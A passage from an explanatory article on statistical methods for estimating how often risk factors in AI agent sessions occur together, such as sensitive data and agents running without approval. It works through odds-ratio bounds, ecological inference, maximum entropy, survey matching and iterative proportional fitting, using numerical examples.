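Someone who believes that the odds ratio is between 1 and 4 can therefore narrow the range from 0–25% to about 10–16%. At an odds ratio of 4, agents run unsupervised in 41% of sessions with sensitive data and 15% of the others, so the assumption still allows a big difference between the two.

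The method also helps with rare factors. In the earlier bank example, the share of money-moving sessions without supervision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An odds ratio between 1 and 4 narrows that range to 25–57%.

With three factors, limits on the pairs narrow the range less. If every pair among the hypothetical survey factors has an odds ratio between 1 and 4, the pairs overlap in at most 19.0%, 16.2% and 13.3% of sessions. The share of sessions with all three factors is then between 0% and 13.3%. The lower end stays at 0% because sessions with two of the factors might never have the third.

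The analyst has to accept both limits, and either could be wrong. The lower limit of 1 rules out firms that insist on approval whenever customer data is involved, a sensible policy that some firms surely have. The upper limit of 4 may be too low, since the credit-card debts and car loans in the earlier example had an odds ratio between about 2 and 8, depending on how common the more common debt was.

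AI surveys don't supply odds ratios unless they publish the pair table, which already shows how often the two factors occur together. A limit on the odds ratio would more likely come from a small study in a few firms. Odds ratios are useful here because they don't change if the study includes too many sessions of one kind. If researchers sample twice as many sessions with sensitive data, the numbers with and without supervision both double, so the odds of supervision in those sessions stay the same. But the analyst must still assume that the link is about as strong in other firms as in the ones studied.

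### A stated direction

People often don't know the odds ratio, but they may think that two factors tend to occur together. That belief alone raises the lower end of the range to the independence figure, so 0–25% becomes 10–25%.

Elzayn and colleagues show how to learn more from such beliefs when there are strata. They work on ecological inference, which means estimating how two traits combine in individuals from group-level shares of each trait. They separate two associations that are easy to confuse. For AI sessions, the within-industry association is whether agents run unsupervised more often in sessions with sensitive data than in other sessions in the same industry. The between-industry association is whether, among sessions with sensitive data or among those without it, agents run unsupervised more often in industries that handle more sensitive data.

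Suppose that sensitive data occurs in 70% of sessions in regulated industries and 10% elsewhere, and that unsupervised agents occur in 40% and 10%. The overall rates are again 40% and 25%. Based on the rates within each group alone, the two factors could occur together in 5% to 25% of all sessions.

If the two factors were independent within each stratum, their overlap would be the product of their rates, which is 28% in regulated industries and 1% elsewhere, or 14.5% on average. If they are positively associated within each stratum, the overall overlap is at least 14.5%.

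If supervision depended only on whether a session has sensitive data, and not on the industry, a straight line through the two industry strata would give the overlap. The share of unsupervised sessions rises from 10% to 40% as the share with sensitive data rises from 10% to 70%, so the line reaches 55% where every session has sensitive data. Since 40% of all sessions have sensitive data, the overlap would be 0.40 × 0.55, or 22%. But if industries with more sensitive data also supervise their agents less in every kind of session, part of the slope comes from the industry, and 22% is an upper limit.

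| Association within industries | Association between industries | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | 5% to 25% |
| positive | unknown | 14.5% to 25% |
| unknown | positive | 5% to 22% |
| positive | positive | 14.5% to 22% |
| negative | positive | 5% to 14.5% |

The last two rows use the same survey figures, but their ranges share only one value, 14.5%. They differ only because the analyst makes different assumptions about what happens within industries.

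In the vaccination study, the researchers expected both associations to be negative, with Republicans less likely to get the vaccine than their neighbours, and people of either party less likely to get it in Republican counties. The first assumption alone narrowed the range by 45%, and the second alone narrowed it by 22%. The researchers preferred the weaker assumption that the associations are either both negative or both positive. This narrowed the range by 67%, to a Republican rate between 5.5 and 47.9 points lower.

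Elzayn and colleagues checked the assumption by matching voter registrations to health records for about 1.3 million people, and found that both associations were negative. This supports the assumption but doesn't test the final range, because nobody knows the true gap for the whole country. The matched people may also differ from voters in general.

The two associations can run in opposite directions, and then the assumption gives the wrong answer. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, describe an example from the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. White voters supported him more strongly where more Black people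 lived. An analyst who assumed that both associations ran in the same direction would have concluded that Black voters were more likely than white voters to support Wallace.

AI use could easily have this pattern. Banks might give agents more freedom than other firms, because they can afford better tools, but still require approval whenever an agent touches customer records. A single survey with separate results for each industry doesn't show whether banks do this. The direction of the relationship has to come from a small sample of individual sessions or from people who know these workplaces, who may disagree.

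### A link that changes steadily with the group's make-up

Jiang, King and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, make a different assumption, which doesn't require a direction. They let people's behaviour depend on the make-up of their group, as long as it changes along a straight line. They call this a linear contextual effect. In the AI example, if *X* is an industry's share of sessions with sensitive data, the average share of unsupervised sessions would be

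- *w*₀ + *w*₁*X* among sessions without sensitive data
- *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* among sessions with it

Weighting these by the shares of the two kinds of session gives the industry's overall rate of unsupervised agents:

*w*₀ + (*b*₀ − *w*₀ + *w*₁)*X* + (*b*₁ − *w*₁)*X*²

An analyst can fit this curve to the industry figures. The fit gives three numbers, the constant and the coefficients of *X* and *X*², but the model has four unknowns, so one of them, say *w*₁, stays free. Its range is limited because the straight line for sessions without sensitive data has to stay inside the average Fréchet bounds for every value of *X*.

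The 2018 preprint of the paper by Jiang, King and colleagues includes a simple example. In AI terms, suppose that industries are spread evenly from those with no sensitive data to those where every session has it, and that agents run unsupervised in 10% of sessions in every industry. Half of all sessions then have sensitive data. On their own, the rates within each industry limit the share of sessions with both risk factors to between 0.5% and 9.5%. Adding the linear model restricts *w*₁ to between −0.1 and 0.1 and narrows that share to between 3.3% and 6.7%.

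This method has been tested the most thoroughly against known answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 8,430 datasets with a known overlap, hid the overlap, and estimated a range for it from the group-level shares. They proposed a rule for when to use the model, and 88% of the datasets met it. For those, the range was on average about 44% narrower than the range from the strata alone, and it contained the true overlap about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, the method uses the range from the strata.

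*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2019) explains in its appendix how an analyst can check a model without knowing the truth. The model's range must overlap with the range from the strata if the model is right and there is plenty of data. If the two don't overlap, the model's assumption is probably wrong or there are too few groups.

This check can miss a failure. In an example from the preprint, agents run unsupervised in a third of sessions in every industry, and the linear model puts the rate among sessions with sensitive data between 22% and 44%. But if the true effects are curved and cancel out exactly, the industry figures are the same, and the true rate can be 17%. The researchers think such cancellation is rare, and the 99% success rate suggests they are right for the kinds of data they tested.

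Those data were mostly about people and places, such as literacy, deaths and voter registration, so the success rate may not carry over to AI use. In the preprint's smaller collection of 459 datasets, most of the misses came from data on gender, where nearly every area has a share close to half and the model has little variation to use. Every dataset in that collection had at least 145 areas, and half had 478 or more. An AI survey that reports results for a dozen industries has far too few points to fit a curve with any confidence. A software vendor with usage figures for several hundred client firms might have enough, but it could often count the overlap directly.

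## The second view: estimate the overlap by assuming how the factors are linked

A company with a million AI sessions a year can't decide how many reviewers to hire if it knows only that between 0 and 250,000 sessions are exposed, and an insurer has to charge a single premium. People who favour a single estimate think somebody has to choose a number, so an analyst who knows the subject should choose it openly.

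Someone who declines to assume how the factors are linked may still end up acting on a single estimate. Minimax regret, for instance, led a firm to the same purchase as believing the midpoint of the range. An analyst who assumes independence and gets 3% has at least given a reason for the figure. A colleague who knows that the same careless teams cause most of the trouble can object to that reason and suggest a better assumption.

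Official statisticians sometimes accept this trade-off. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, matches separate surveys to study household income, consumption and wealth together. Oehler writes in *Joint distribution of income, consumption and wealth* that the strong assumptions make the results only experimental, but that no other method can currently produce such data for every EU country.

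Brett Slatkin, a software engineer, argued the opposite in 2014 on his blog One Big Fluke. He thinks that anyone who hasn't measured a combination is making a wild guess about it. He also claimed that nothing limits the error, which goes too far, since surveys of each pair of factors narrow the range of possible overlaps.

### Multiplying the rates

The simplest estimate is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 3%. It assumes that each pair of factors is independent. It also assumes that agents run unsupervised in 25% of the sessions that have both sensitive data and an opaque intermediary, the same rate as in other sessions.

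The usual defence of multiplying is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For a table whose cells hold the shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the cells. Under this principle, the analyst chooses the table with the highest entropy among those that fit the known figures, because any other choice would add a pattern that the figures don't support.

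For two factors with rates *a* and *b* and overlap *x*, the slope of the entropy as *x* changes is

log[(*a* − *x*)(*b* − *x*)] − log[*x*(1 − *a* − *b* + *x*)]

The entropy peaks where this slope is zero, so the two products in square brackets are equal there. Multiplying them out and cancelling leaves *x* = *ab*, the overlap expected if the factors are independent. With rates of 40% and 25%, the entropy is 1.78 bits at an overlap of 10%, compared with 1.56 bits at 0% and 1.35 bits at 25%.

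Counting the possible arrangements gives the same answer. Suppose 8 of 20 sessions involve sensitive data and 5 run unsupervised. There are 15,504 ways to choose the 5 unsupervised sessions. In 6,160 of them, 2 of the 5 involve sensitive data, so the overlap is 10% of all sessions. In only 56, all 5 involve sensitive data. With thousands of sessions in the same proportions, nearly every arrangement has an overlap close to 10%.

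The maximum-entropy argument treats all arrangements as equally likely, as if agents were assigned to sessions at random. But in a workplace, employees choose their tools and security teams write rules, usually with the sensitivity of the data in mind. Maximum entropy is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it provides no evidence about what people do.

The actual overlap in a population can be far from the product of the separate rates. In the household-finance example from *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, 28.0% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but multiplying the two rates gives 21.1%, which is about a quarter too low.

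Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined a larger case, a dataset of a million fictional Koreans that the chip company NVIDIA released for AI research. According to its documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence a person's occupation independently. The dataset's shares by age, sex and province closely match official statistics. But the association between field of study and occupation, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for complete, is 0.080, compared with 0.236 in a survey of real graduates. The association between sex and occupation is 0.209 instead of 0.362, although the conclusion about sex depends partly on how Bae sorted the job titles.

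### Independence within subgroups

An analyst with separate rates for each industry can assume the factors are independent within each industry instead of overall. The table applies this assumption to the two stratified cases from earlier, in which each group of industries accounts for half of all sessions.

| | Regulated industries | Other industries | Estimate for all sessions | Range without the assumption |
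|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% × 45% = 31.5% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | 16% | 7.5% to 25% |
| Case B | 70% × 10% = 7% | 10% × 40% = 4% | 5.5% | 0% to 10% |

Multiplying the overall rates of 40% and 25% gives 10% in both cases. In case A, the industries with more sensitive data also have more unsupervised agents, which adds 6 percentage points to the overlap. In case B they have fewer, which removes 4.5 percentage points.

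The overall product is hard to defend in case B because 10% is the top of the range. It could be right only if every unsupervised session in regulated industries involved sensitive data and every session with sensitive data elsewhere ran unsupervised.

Strata can matter even more with three factors. In the earlier example, a fifth of sessions were in finance teams, where the three factors had rates of 95%, 90% and 80%. If the factors are independent among finance teams and among everyone else, all three occur together in 14% of sessions, nearly five times the 3% from multiplying the overall rates.

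These estimates are right only if the industry accounts for the whole link between the factors. In the household-finance data, whether people owned investments such as stocks accounts for little of the link between the two debts. Assuming independence among owners and among non-owners raises the estimate only from 21.1% to 21.2%, still far from 28.0%. The odds ratio between the debts was still 2.7 in one group and 3.7 in the other.

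Some companies now sell simulated survey respondents, and an analyst might hope to use them to estimate how the factors are linked. The same paper tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Jev's probabilities implied that 16.1% of people had both debts, a worse estimate than multiplying the true rates gives, partly because Jev also underestimated how common each debt was. Reversing the order of the two debt questions changed the answers of 8.8% of the simulated population.

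### Joining two surveys through shared questions

Statistical matching, or data fusion, applies the same idea to individual records. Suppose one survey asks employees about sensitive data, another asks different employees about agent supervision, and both ask about industry, firm size and job. For each person in the first survey, the analyst finds someone in the second with the same or similar answers to the shared questions and copies that person's answer about supervision. The analyst then cross-tabulates the completed file as if the same people had answered everything.

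Most versions assume conditional independence, meaning that among people who gave the same answers to the shared questions, handling sensitive data is unrelated to supervising one's agents. *Structural social capital and health in Italy* (2014), which uses the method, quotes a 1978 warning from the statistician Joseph Kadane that a matched file "only reflects the assumptions used in creating" it.

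Meinfelder and Schaller (2020), in *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information*, tested matching where they knew the truth. They took about 23,400 German and French households from the EU's main survey of income and living conditions. A thousand times, they drew a sample, split it into two files of 400 households, hid different variables in each, and matched the files through seven shared questions. They compared two techniques:

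- Random hot deck sorts households into groups by their shared answers and copies values from a random household in the same group. Eurostat had proposed this version.
- Predictive mean matching uses the shared answers to predict the missing value for every household, then copies the real value from the household with the closest prediction.

| True correlation | Random hot deck | Predictive mean matching |
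|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

On average, both techniques underestimated every link, the hot deck by about a third to a half. Increasing the file that supplied the values from 400 households to 3,600 hardly helped. The hot deck lost information because it sorted income into five broad groups, while predictive mean matching used the exact amounts.

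This was a favourable test. No file contained both income and consumption, so Meinfelder and Schaller used other income measures in place of consumption. One shared question, household income, had a correlation of 0.97 with the values they were trying to recover. A survey of AI use is unlikely to have a shared question even half as informative.

### What the shared questions have to explain

Matching works only if the shared questions account for everything that makes the two factors occur together or apart. If cautious people both keep customer records out of prompts and approve every agent step, the surveys have to measure caution or something close to it. Industry and firm size won't be enough if cautious and careless people work in the same firms.

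In *Statistical matching of EU-SILC and the Household Budget Survey*, Serafino and Tonkin (2017) matched household spending to data on income and material deprivation in six countries. They kept only shared questions that helped to predict both spending and deprivation and had similar distributions of answers in the two surveys. In the British data they had to drop marital status, because only one survey counted cohabiting couples as married.

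The matched file reproduced average spending well across income groups and household types. But these checks compare spending with characteristics the spending survey already recorded. They can't show whether the link between spending and deprivation is right, because neither survey recorded both. Serafino and Tonkin acknowledge that the matched data can't test conditional independence, and they cite a textbook's view that it rarely holds in practice.

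They call the lack of common definitions across surveys the greatest barrier to matching. For some other countries, they couldn't make the two surveys comparable enough, although both are official and coordinated at the European level.

Publishers of AI statistics do not coordinate this way. The Dragos test covered routes to models, the study of dangerous commands covered 1,053 paid developers, and the review of the trifecta covered 100 agent products. They share no respondents or questions, so there is nothing to match on. Even when two publishers both survey employees, they usually release percentages instead of individual answers. A reader can then use only the subgroup tables, and only if their categories agree.

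Serafino and Tonkin recommend "hooks", a few questions added to one survey because they are strongly related to what the other survey measures. Surveys about sensitive data and about agents could both ask, in the same words, whether the employee's last session used a company-approved tool. The answers would probably explain more of the link between the two factors than industry does.

A small study that measures both factors together would help more, and *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) discusses ways to include such data. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, start from the conditional-independence estimate and shift it towards pairings that score higher on a chosen compatibility formula. They prove that this improves the estimate under certain conditions, but the analyst still has to choose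 a suitable formula.

### Updating an old or partial cross-tabulation

Sometimes a cross-tabulation exists but is out of date or comes from a small sample. Iterative proportional fitting adjusts it to match new marginal prevalences. The analyst multiplies each row by the number that makes its total correct, does the same for each column, and repeats until both sets of totals are correct.

Suppose a software vendor cross-tabulated 1,000 sessions last year, when 30% involved sensitive data and 20% ran unsupervised. This year's rates are 40% and 25%.

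| | Sensitive, unsupervised | Sensitive, supervised | Not sensitive, unsupervised | Not sensitive, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's table | 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| After adjusting rows | 133 | 267 | 86 | 514 |
| After adjusting columns | 152 | 256 | 98 | 494 |
| After adjusting rows again | 149 | 251 | 99 | 501 |
| Final table | 150 | 250 | 100 | 500 |

The estimated overlap is 15%, compared with 10% under independence. *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method* (Naszodi, 2023) explains that each adjustment multiplies the top and bottom of the odds ratio by the same number, so the odds ratio never changes. It is 3 in both the first and last rows of the table. The analyst therefore combines this year's rates with the strength of the link from last year.

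Among all tables with the new totals, the final table is also the closest to the old one by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Bayes-raking* (2019) credits this result to Ireland and Kullback in 1968. If the analyst has no old table and starts with 250 sessions in every cell, the odds ratio is 1 and the procedure gives the independence figure, 10%. Maximum entropy is therefore the special case in which the starting table contains no information.

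The procedure can also combine surveys that each cover a pair of factors. For the clustered workplace, an analyst can start with eight equal cells and adjust them to match the three pairwise tables in turn. This gives an estimate that 16.8% of sessions have all three factors. The true figure is 18%, and the pairwise tables alone allow anything from 15% to 19%. The three single rates would have given an estimate of 3%, so most of the improvement comes from the additional data.

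Naszodi considers the procedure suitable for completing a table from a random sample of the same population. For example, the vendor could inspect a random 200 of this year's sessions and fit the results to this year's rates. The fitted table is then the one that makes the observed sample most probable. Very small samples are a problem because a cell that is empty by chance stays at zero however many times the analyst multiplies it.

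Applying one year's link to another year is riskier. Naszodi notes that the procedure's inventors, Stephan and Deming, warned in 1940 that it was "not by itself useful for prediction". In Naszodi's study of marriages between Americans with different levels of education, the procedure indicated that social cohesion fell steadily from 1980 to 2010. An alternative that Naszodi helped develop showed a rise followed by a fall, which agreed better with surveys of what people wanted in a partner. In the vendor's case, a new rule requiring approval for agents that touch customer data could have eliminated the link. The overlap would then be 10%, and the vendor could not detect the mistake from this year's separate rates.

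### Estimates and ranges in fairness testing

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, compared single estimates with the full range on a practical problem. A bank wants to know whether its loan model disadvantages an ethnic group, but its records contain savings and occupation, not ethnicity. A census table contains occupation and ethnicity, so occupation is the shared question. The quantity to estimate is disparate impact, one group's approval rate divided by the other's. American regulators treat a value below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

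In simulations with three yes-or-no variables, the researchers created 1,000 random populations and made 25 pairs of separate tables for each, 24 of which deliberately disagreed about the shared variable. For each of the 25,000 cases, they calculated disparate impact under up to 10,000 joint distributions that fitted the tables. The range of results always contained the true value, but its average width was 1.83, which is too wide to tell, in most cases, whether disparate impact is above or below a threshold of 0.8.

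The average over all the possible distributions was a much better guess. It was only 0.01 too low on average, although the errors in individual cases had a spread of 0.41. It did well partly because the researchers drew the true populations at random, so the factors had no systematic tendency to cluster, though they may in a workplace.

They also split each of three real datasets in two and estimated disparate impact from the two parts. One method assumes conditional independence given the shared question. The other, latent naive Bayes, assumes that people belong to hidden groups within which all the variables are independent. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true ratio.

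| Dataset | People | Shared question | Error with conditional independence | Error with hidden groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,278 | risk score | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Adult (income) | 45,222 | marital status | 0.047 | 0.162 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | housing | 0.178 | 0.190 |

The estimates were almost perfect for COMPAS, but the error of 0.18 for German Credit could easily move a lender across the 0.8 line. The dataset is small, so chance probably explains some of that error. The choice of shared question probably matters too, since a risk score carries much more information about a defendant than housing does about a borrower.

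In a companion paper with the same main title, Ramineni and colleagues showed that one good shared question can make the estimates more accurate. For the Adult data, they used whether a person was a spouse in the household. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true tables of sex and income was 0.001, compared with 0.026 when they assumed that all the variables were independent. For race and income, it was 0.002 compared with 0.005.

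An auditor with only the two separate files couldn't have known whether the estimate was as good as the one for COMPAS or as poor as the one for German Credit. In the Adult data the auditor wouldn't have needed an estimate, because every possible value of disparate impact was below 0.8 when the researchers reduced the data to three yes-or-no variables.

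## King's ecological inference and what it needs

When separate rates exist for many groups, an analyst can also compare how the two rates vary across groups. Suppose that sectors with more sensitive data also run more agents without step-by-step approval. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the unsupervised agents are working in the sensitive sessions. Several methods of ecological inference use this comparison to produce a single estimate of the overlap.

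### The ecological fallacy

The political scientist Gary King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, traces ecological inference back to 1919, when William Ogburn and Inez Goltra wanted to know how newly enfranchised women in Portland, Oregon, had voted in several referendums. The ballot was secret, so they compared each precinct's share of women voters with its share of "no" votes. They reasoned that if precincts with more women voted "no" more often, women had probably done so more often than men.

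They also saw how this could fail, and King illustrates the problem with two precincts of 100 voters each. In the first, 40 voters are women and 40 people vote "no". In the second, both numbers are 60. These totals fit a case in which every woman voted "no" and every man voted "yes". They also fit a case in which 80 of the 100 men and only 20 of the 100 women voted "no". In that case, all 40 "no" votes in the first precinct came from men, and the 60 in the second came from its 40 men and 20 of its women.

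The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two traits go together in individuals because they go together in groups. "Ecological" here means measured for a whole environment, such as a precinct or a county. William Robinson made the problem famous in a 1950 article that warned researchers never to infer individual behaviour from group figures. According to King, many researchers then turned from group-level data to surveys of individuals, while statisticians started looking for a safe way to make the inference.

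In 1968, George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with more Black residents because of how white voters behaved. An analyst comparing those counties would have wrongly concluded that Black voters supported him. Kuriwaki and McCartan also plot the figures for South Carolina, where Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents. An analyst there would have correctly guessed that Black voters rejected him, so the same comparison can lead to a correct conclusion in one state and a wrong one in another.

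### One equation for each sector

The group figures do obey one exact rule. For any sector, let *X* be the share of sessions with sensitive data and *T* the share in which an agent runs without approval. Let *b* be the rate of unsupervised agents among the sector's sensitive sessions and *w* the rate among its other sessions. Then

*T* = *bX* + *w*(1 − *X*)

This accounting identity requires no assumptions, because it only adds up the unsupervised sessions of both types. The surveys supply *X* and *T*, and the analyst wants to estimate *b*, because the joint prevalence in the sector is *bX*.

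With *X* = 0.40 and *T* = 0.25, *b* can range from 0 to 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, which occurs when every sensitive session is also unsupervised. These limits are the Duncan–Davis bounds of 1953, and multiplying them by 0.40 gives the range of 0% to 25% for the overlap. The identity also determines *w* for each value of *b*, as these examples show.

| *b*, rate in sensitive sessions | *w*, rate in other sessions | Joint prevalence |
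|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 16% |
| 55% | 5% | 22% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 25% |

More sectors don't solve the problem by themselves. Two hundred sectors give two hundred equations but four hundred unknowns, because each sector has its own *b* and *w*. Every method that produces a single estimate therefore has to assume that the sectors have something in common.

### Goodman's regression

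The statistician Leo Goodman proposed the simplest such assumption in 1953 and developed it in 1959. If *b* and *w* are the same in every sector, the accounting identity describes a straight line:

*T* = *w* + (*b* − *w*)*X*

The analyst plots each sector as a point, with *X* on the horizontal axis and *T* on the vertical, and fits a line through the points. The line's height at *X* = 0, where no session is sensitive, estimates *w*, and its height at *X* = 1 estimates *b*. The straight line that gave an overlap of 22% for regulated and other industries was a Goodman regression with only two points.

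Here is an example with five sectors of equal size.

| Sector | Sensitive data (*X*) | Unsupervised agents (*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 10% | 10% |
| Media | 25% | 18% |
| Software | 40% | 24% |
| Insurance | 55% | 33% |
| Health care | 70% | 40% |

The best-fitting line is the same as in the two-point case. It implies that 55% of sensitive sessions and 5% of others have unsupervised agents, so the estimated overlap is again 22%. Without the assumption, the five pairs of rates are consistent with any overlap from 2% to 25%.

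The same table is also consistent with a very different explanation. Suppose agents run unsupervised equally often in both types of session within each sector, but sectors with more sensitive data supervise both types less. The overlap is then the average of the five products *XT*, which is about 12%. The statistician David Freedman and colleagues built a model on this idea in 1991 to challenge Goodman's. Both models imply the same straight line, so the quality of the fit doesn't show which one is right.

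Goodman warned against using the method where its assumptions fail, but King writes that later researchers often ignored the warning for lack of an alternative. To apply the Voting Rights Act, American courts need to know whether racial groups vote differently, and the Supreme Court accepted Goodman's regression for this purpose in 1986.

King saw the result in 1994 while consulting for Ohio at a Cleveland trial over the state's electoral districts. An expert witness for the other side reported that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had supported the Democratic candidate. Of the witness's 23 such estimates, 13 were above 100%. A fitted line can go past 100% because few precincts are entirely Black or entirely white, so the analyst has to extend the line beyond most of the data. The regression also doesn't apply the Duncan–Davis bounds, which rule out such figures.

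### King's tomography lines

For decades, researchers argued over whether to use the bounds or a statistical model. King's 1997 method uses both.

It starts by redrawing the data. Picture a square with *b* on the horizontal axis and *w* on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Before any survey, a sector's true pair of rates could be anywhere in the square. Once *X* and *T* are known, the pair must lie on the line

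*w* = *T*/(1 − *X*) − *bX*/(1 − *X*)

For the sector with *X* = 0.40 and *T* = 0.25, the line runs from *w* = 0.417 on the left edge to *b* = 0.625 on the bottom edge. The five rows of the earlier table are points on this line.

King calls a graph of all the sectors' lines a tomography plot, after the medical scans that reconstruct a slice of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. Each sector's line corresponds to one X-ray. The line's angle depends only on *X*, and *T* then determines its position. Sectors with little sensitive data have nearly flat lines, which determine *w* almost exactly but barely constrain *b*. Sectors with a lot of sensitive data have steep lines, which do the reverse. For example, in one Pennsylvania precinct where 88% of adults were Hispanic and turnout was 19%, Hispanic turnout had to be between 7% and 21%, but turnout among everyone else could have been anything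 from 0% to 100%.

A sector's own data don't show where on its line the true point lies. King's model therefore uses information from the other sectors by assuming that all the true points come from one distribution, a truncated bivariate normal. It looks like a single hill on the square, with its peak above the most common combination of *b* and *w*. "Truncated" means that the hill stops at the edges of the square, since a share can't be negative or exceed 100%. Five numbers describe the hill before truncation: the averages of *b* and *w*, the spread of each, and the correlation between them.

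The model makes two further assumptions. The average *b* and *w* must not depend on *X*, and the values of *T* in different sectors must be independent once *X* is known. King finds that violating the second assumption does little harm.

### How the model gets from five numbers to an estimate

Nobody observes the hill, but its five numbers affect how the points scatter in the plot of *T* against *X*. The two averages set the heights of the central line at *X* = 1 and *X* = 0, as in Goodman's regression. The spreads and the correlation determine how far the points stray from that line. Ignoring the truncation, the variance of *T* at a given *X* is

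*s*<sub>b</sub>²*X*² + *s*<sub>w</sub>²(1 − *X*)² + 2*rs*<sub>b</sub>*s*<sub>w</sub>*X*(1 − *X*)

where *s*<sub>b</sub> and *s*<sub>w</sub> are the standard deviations of *b* and *w* (the usual measure of spread) and *r* is their correlation. Near *X* = 1 the scatter comes almost entirely from *b*, and near *X* = 0 from *w*. The correlation affects only the middle of the plot, where a negative correlation makes the points bunch more tightly. It is the hardest of the five to estimate, but King finds that the final answers depend on it only slightly.

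A computer searches for the five numbers that make the observed values of *T* most probable. The height of the resulting hill along each sector's line then shows which points on that line are likely.

Suppose the average *b* is 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average *w* is 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two are uncorrelated. In a sector with *X* = 0.40, the model predicts unsupervised agents in 0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 15% = 27% of sessions. The survey found 25%, so the model has to divide the two-point shortfall between the two types of session.

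King's method divides the 2-point shortfall in proportion to how much each type of session contributes to the variance. Sensitive sessions contribute 0.10² × 0.40² = 0.0016 and the others 0.05² × 0.60² = 0.0009, so sensitive sessions account for 64% of the shortfall, or 1.28 points. Since only 40% of sessions are sensitive, their rate falls by 1.28/0.40 = 3.2 points, to 41.8%. The rate in other sessions falls to 13.8%, and the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of sessions, is the observed 25%.

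The estimated overlap for the sector is 0.40 × 41.8%, or 16.7%. After the adjustment, *b* still has a standard deviation of 6 points, so the 95% range for the overlap is about 12% to 21%. The truncation barely affects these numbers, but it would matter in sectors where the hill lies close to an edge of the square.

The overlap for all sectors is the average of the sector estimates, weighted by number of sessions. Each estimate stays within its sector's bounds, so an impossible figure like 109.63% can't occur. More sectors would make the five numbers more precise, but the range for a single sector would stay about as wide. King considers that width honest, because the sector's records never showed which sessions had both risk factors.

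### The assumption King shares with Goodman

An identifying assumption is one that must hold for any amount of data to determine the answer. Goodman's regression assumes that a sector's average *b* and *w* don't depend on its *X* or its number of sessions. The rates may still differ between sectors for reasons unrelated to a sector's size or how much sensitive data it handles. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this condition "coarsening completely at random", where coarsening means the loss of detail when individual records become group averages.

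A 2026 paper showed that King's basic model needs the same assumption as Goodman's. The model draws every sector's *b* and *w* from one hill-shaped distribution, so it assumes that *b* has the same average among sectors with little sensitive data as among sectors with a lot. The distribution keeps the estimates between 0 and 1 and makes them more precise when this assumption holds, but it does not correct them when sectors with more sensitive data behave differently.

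King's book lists the absence of aggregation bias among its assumptions, but argues that the basic model often gives accurate answers even when this assumption fails, because informative bounds limit how far an estimate can go wrong. In *If the Assumption Fits*, the political scientist Wendy Tam Cho disputes that the bounds make the model robust and demonstrates the problem with six invented precincts of 200 voters each.

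| Precinct | Party leaning | Minority voters | Votes for Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Democratic | 40% | 64% |
| 2 | Republican | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | Democratic | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | Republican | 35% | 37% |
| 5 | Democratic | 70% | 67% |
| 6 | Republican | 50% | 40% |

In the Democratic-leaning precincts, 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters support Clinton. In the Republican-leaning ones, the figures are 50% and 30%. Over all six precincts, 62% of minority voters and 43% of majority voters support him. But the Democratic-leaning precincts also have more minority voters on average, so Goodman's regression and King's basic model both attribute some of the effect of party leaning to minority status. Goodman's regression estimates minority support at 90% and majority support at 20%. King's basic model estimates 77% and 30%, which is closer but still far off.

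The errors in joint prevalence are also large. Minority Clinton voters make up 28% of all voters, but King's model implies 35% and Goodman's regression 41%. Both estimates fall within the bounds of 9% to 44%.

AI use probably breaks the assumption as well. A law firm that works with confidential files all day may have strict rules for agents that handle them, while a retailer that rarely sees such data may have none. In that case *b* falls as *X* rises. *b* could also rise with *X* if firms that constantly work with sensitive data stop treating it as special. Either pattern would bias the estimate, even if the difference between sectors were only moderate.

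### Controlling for differences between groups

The usual remedy is to control for covariates, which are other known characteristics of the groups. In Cho's example the missing covariate is party leaning. Fitting one line to the three Democratic-leaning precincts gives exactly 70% and 60%, and fitting another to the three Republican-leaning ones gives exactly 50% and 30%. Averaging these, weighted by the numbers of voters, gives the true 62% and 43%.

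The assumption becomes weaker. The rates *b* and *w* may now depend on party leaning, but among precincts with the same leaning they must not depend on the minority share or the number of voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan set out the general procedure, which would work like this for AI use:

1. Fit a regression of *T* on *X* and 1 − *X*, and let each of their coefficients vary with the covariates, such as average firm size or the strictness of data-protection law.
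2. For each sector, use the regression to predict what *T* would be if every session were sensitive and the covariates stayed as they are. This prediction is the sector's estimated *b*.
3. Average the predictions, giving each sector a weight equal to its number of sensitive sessions.

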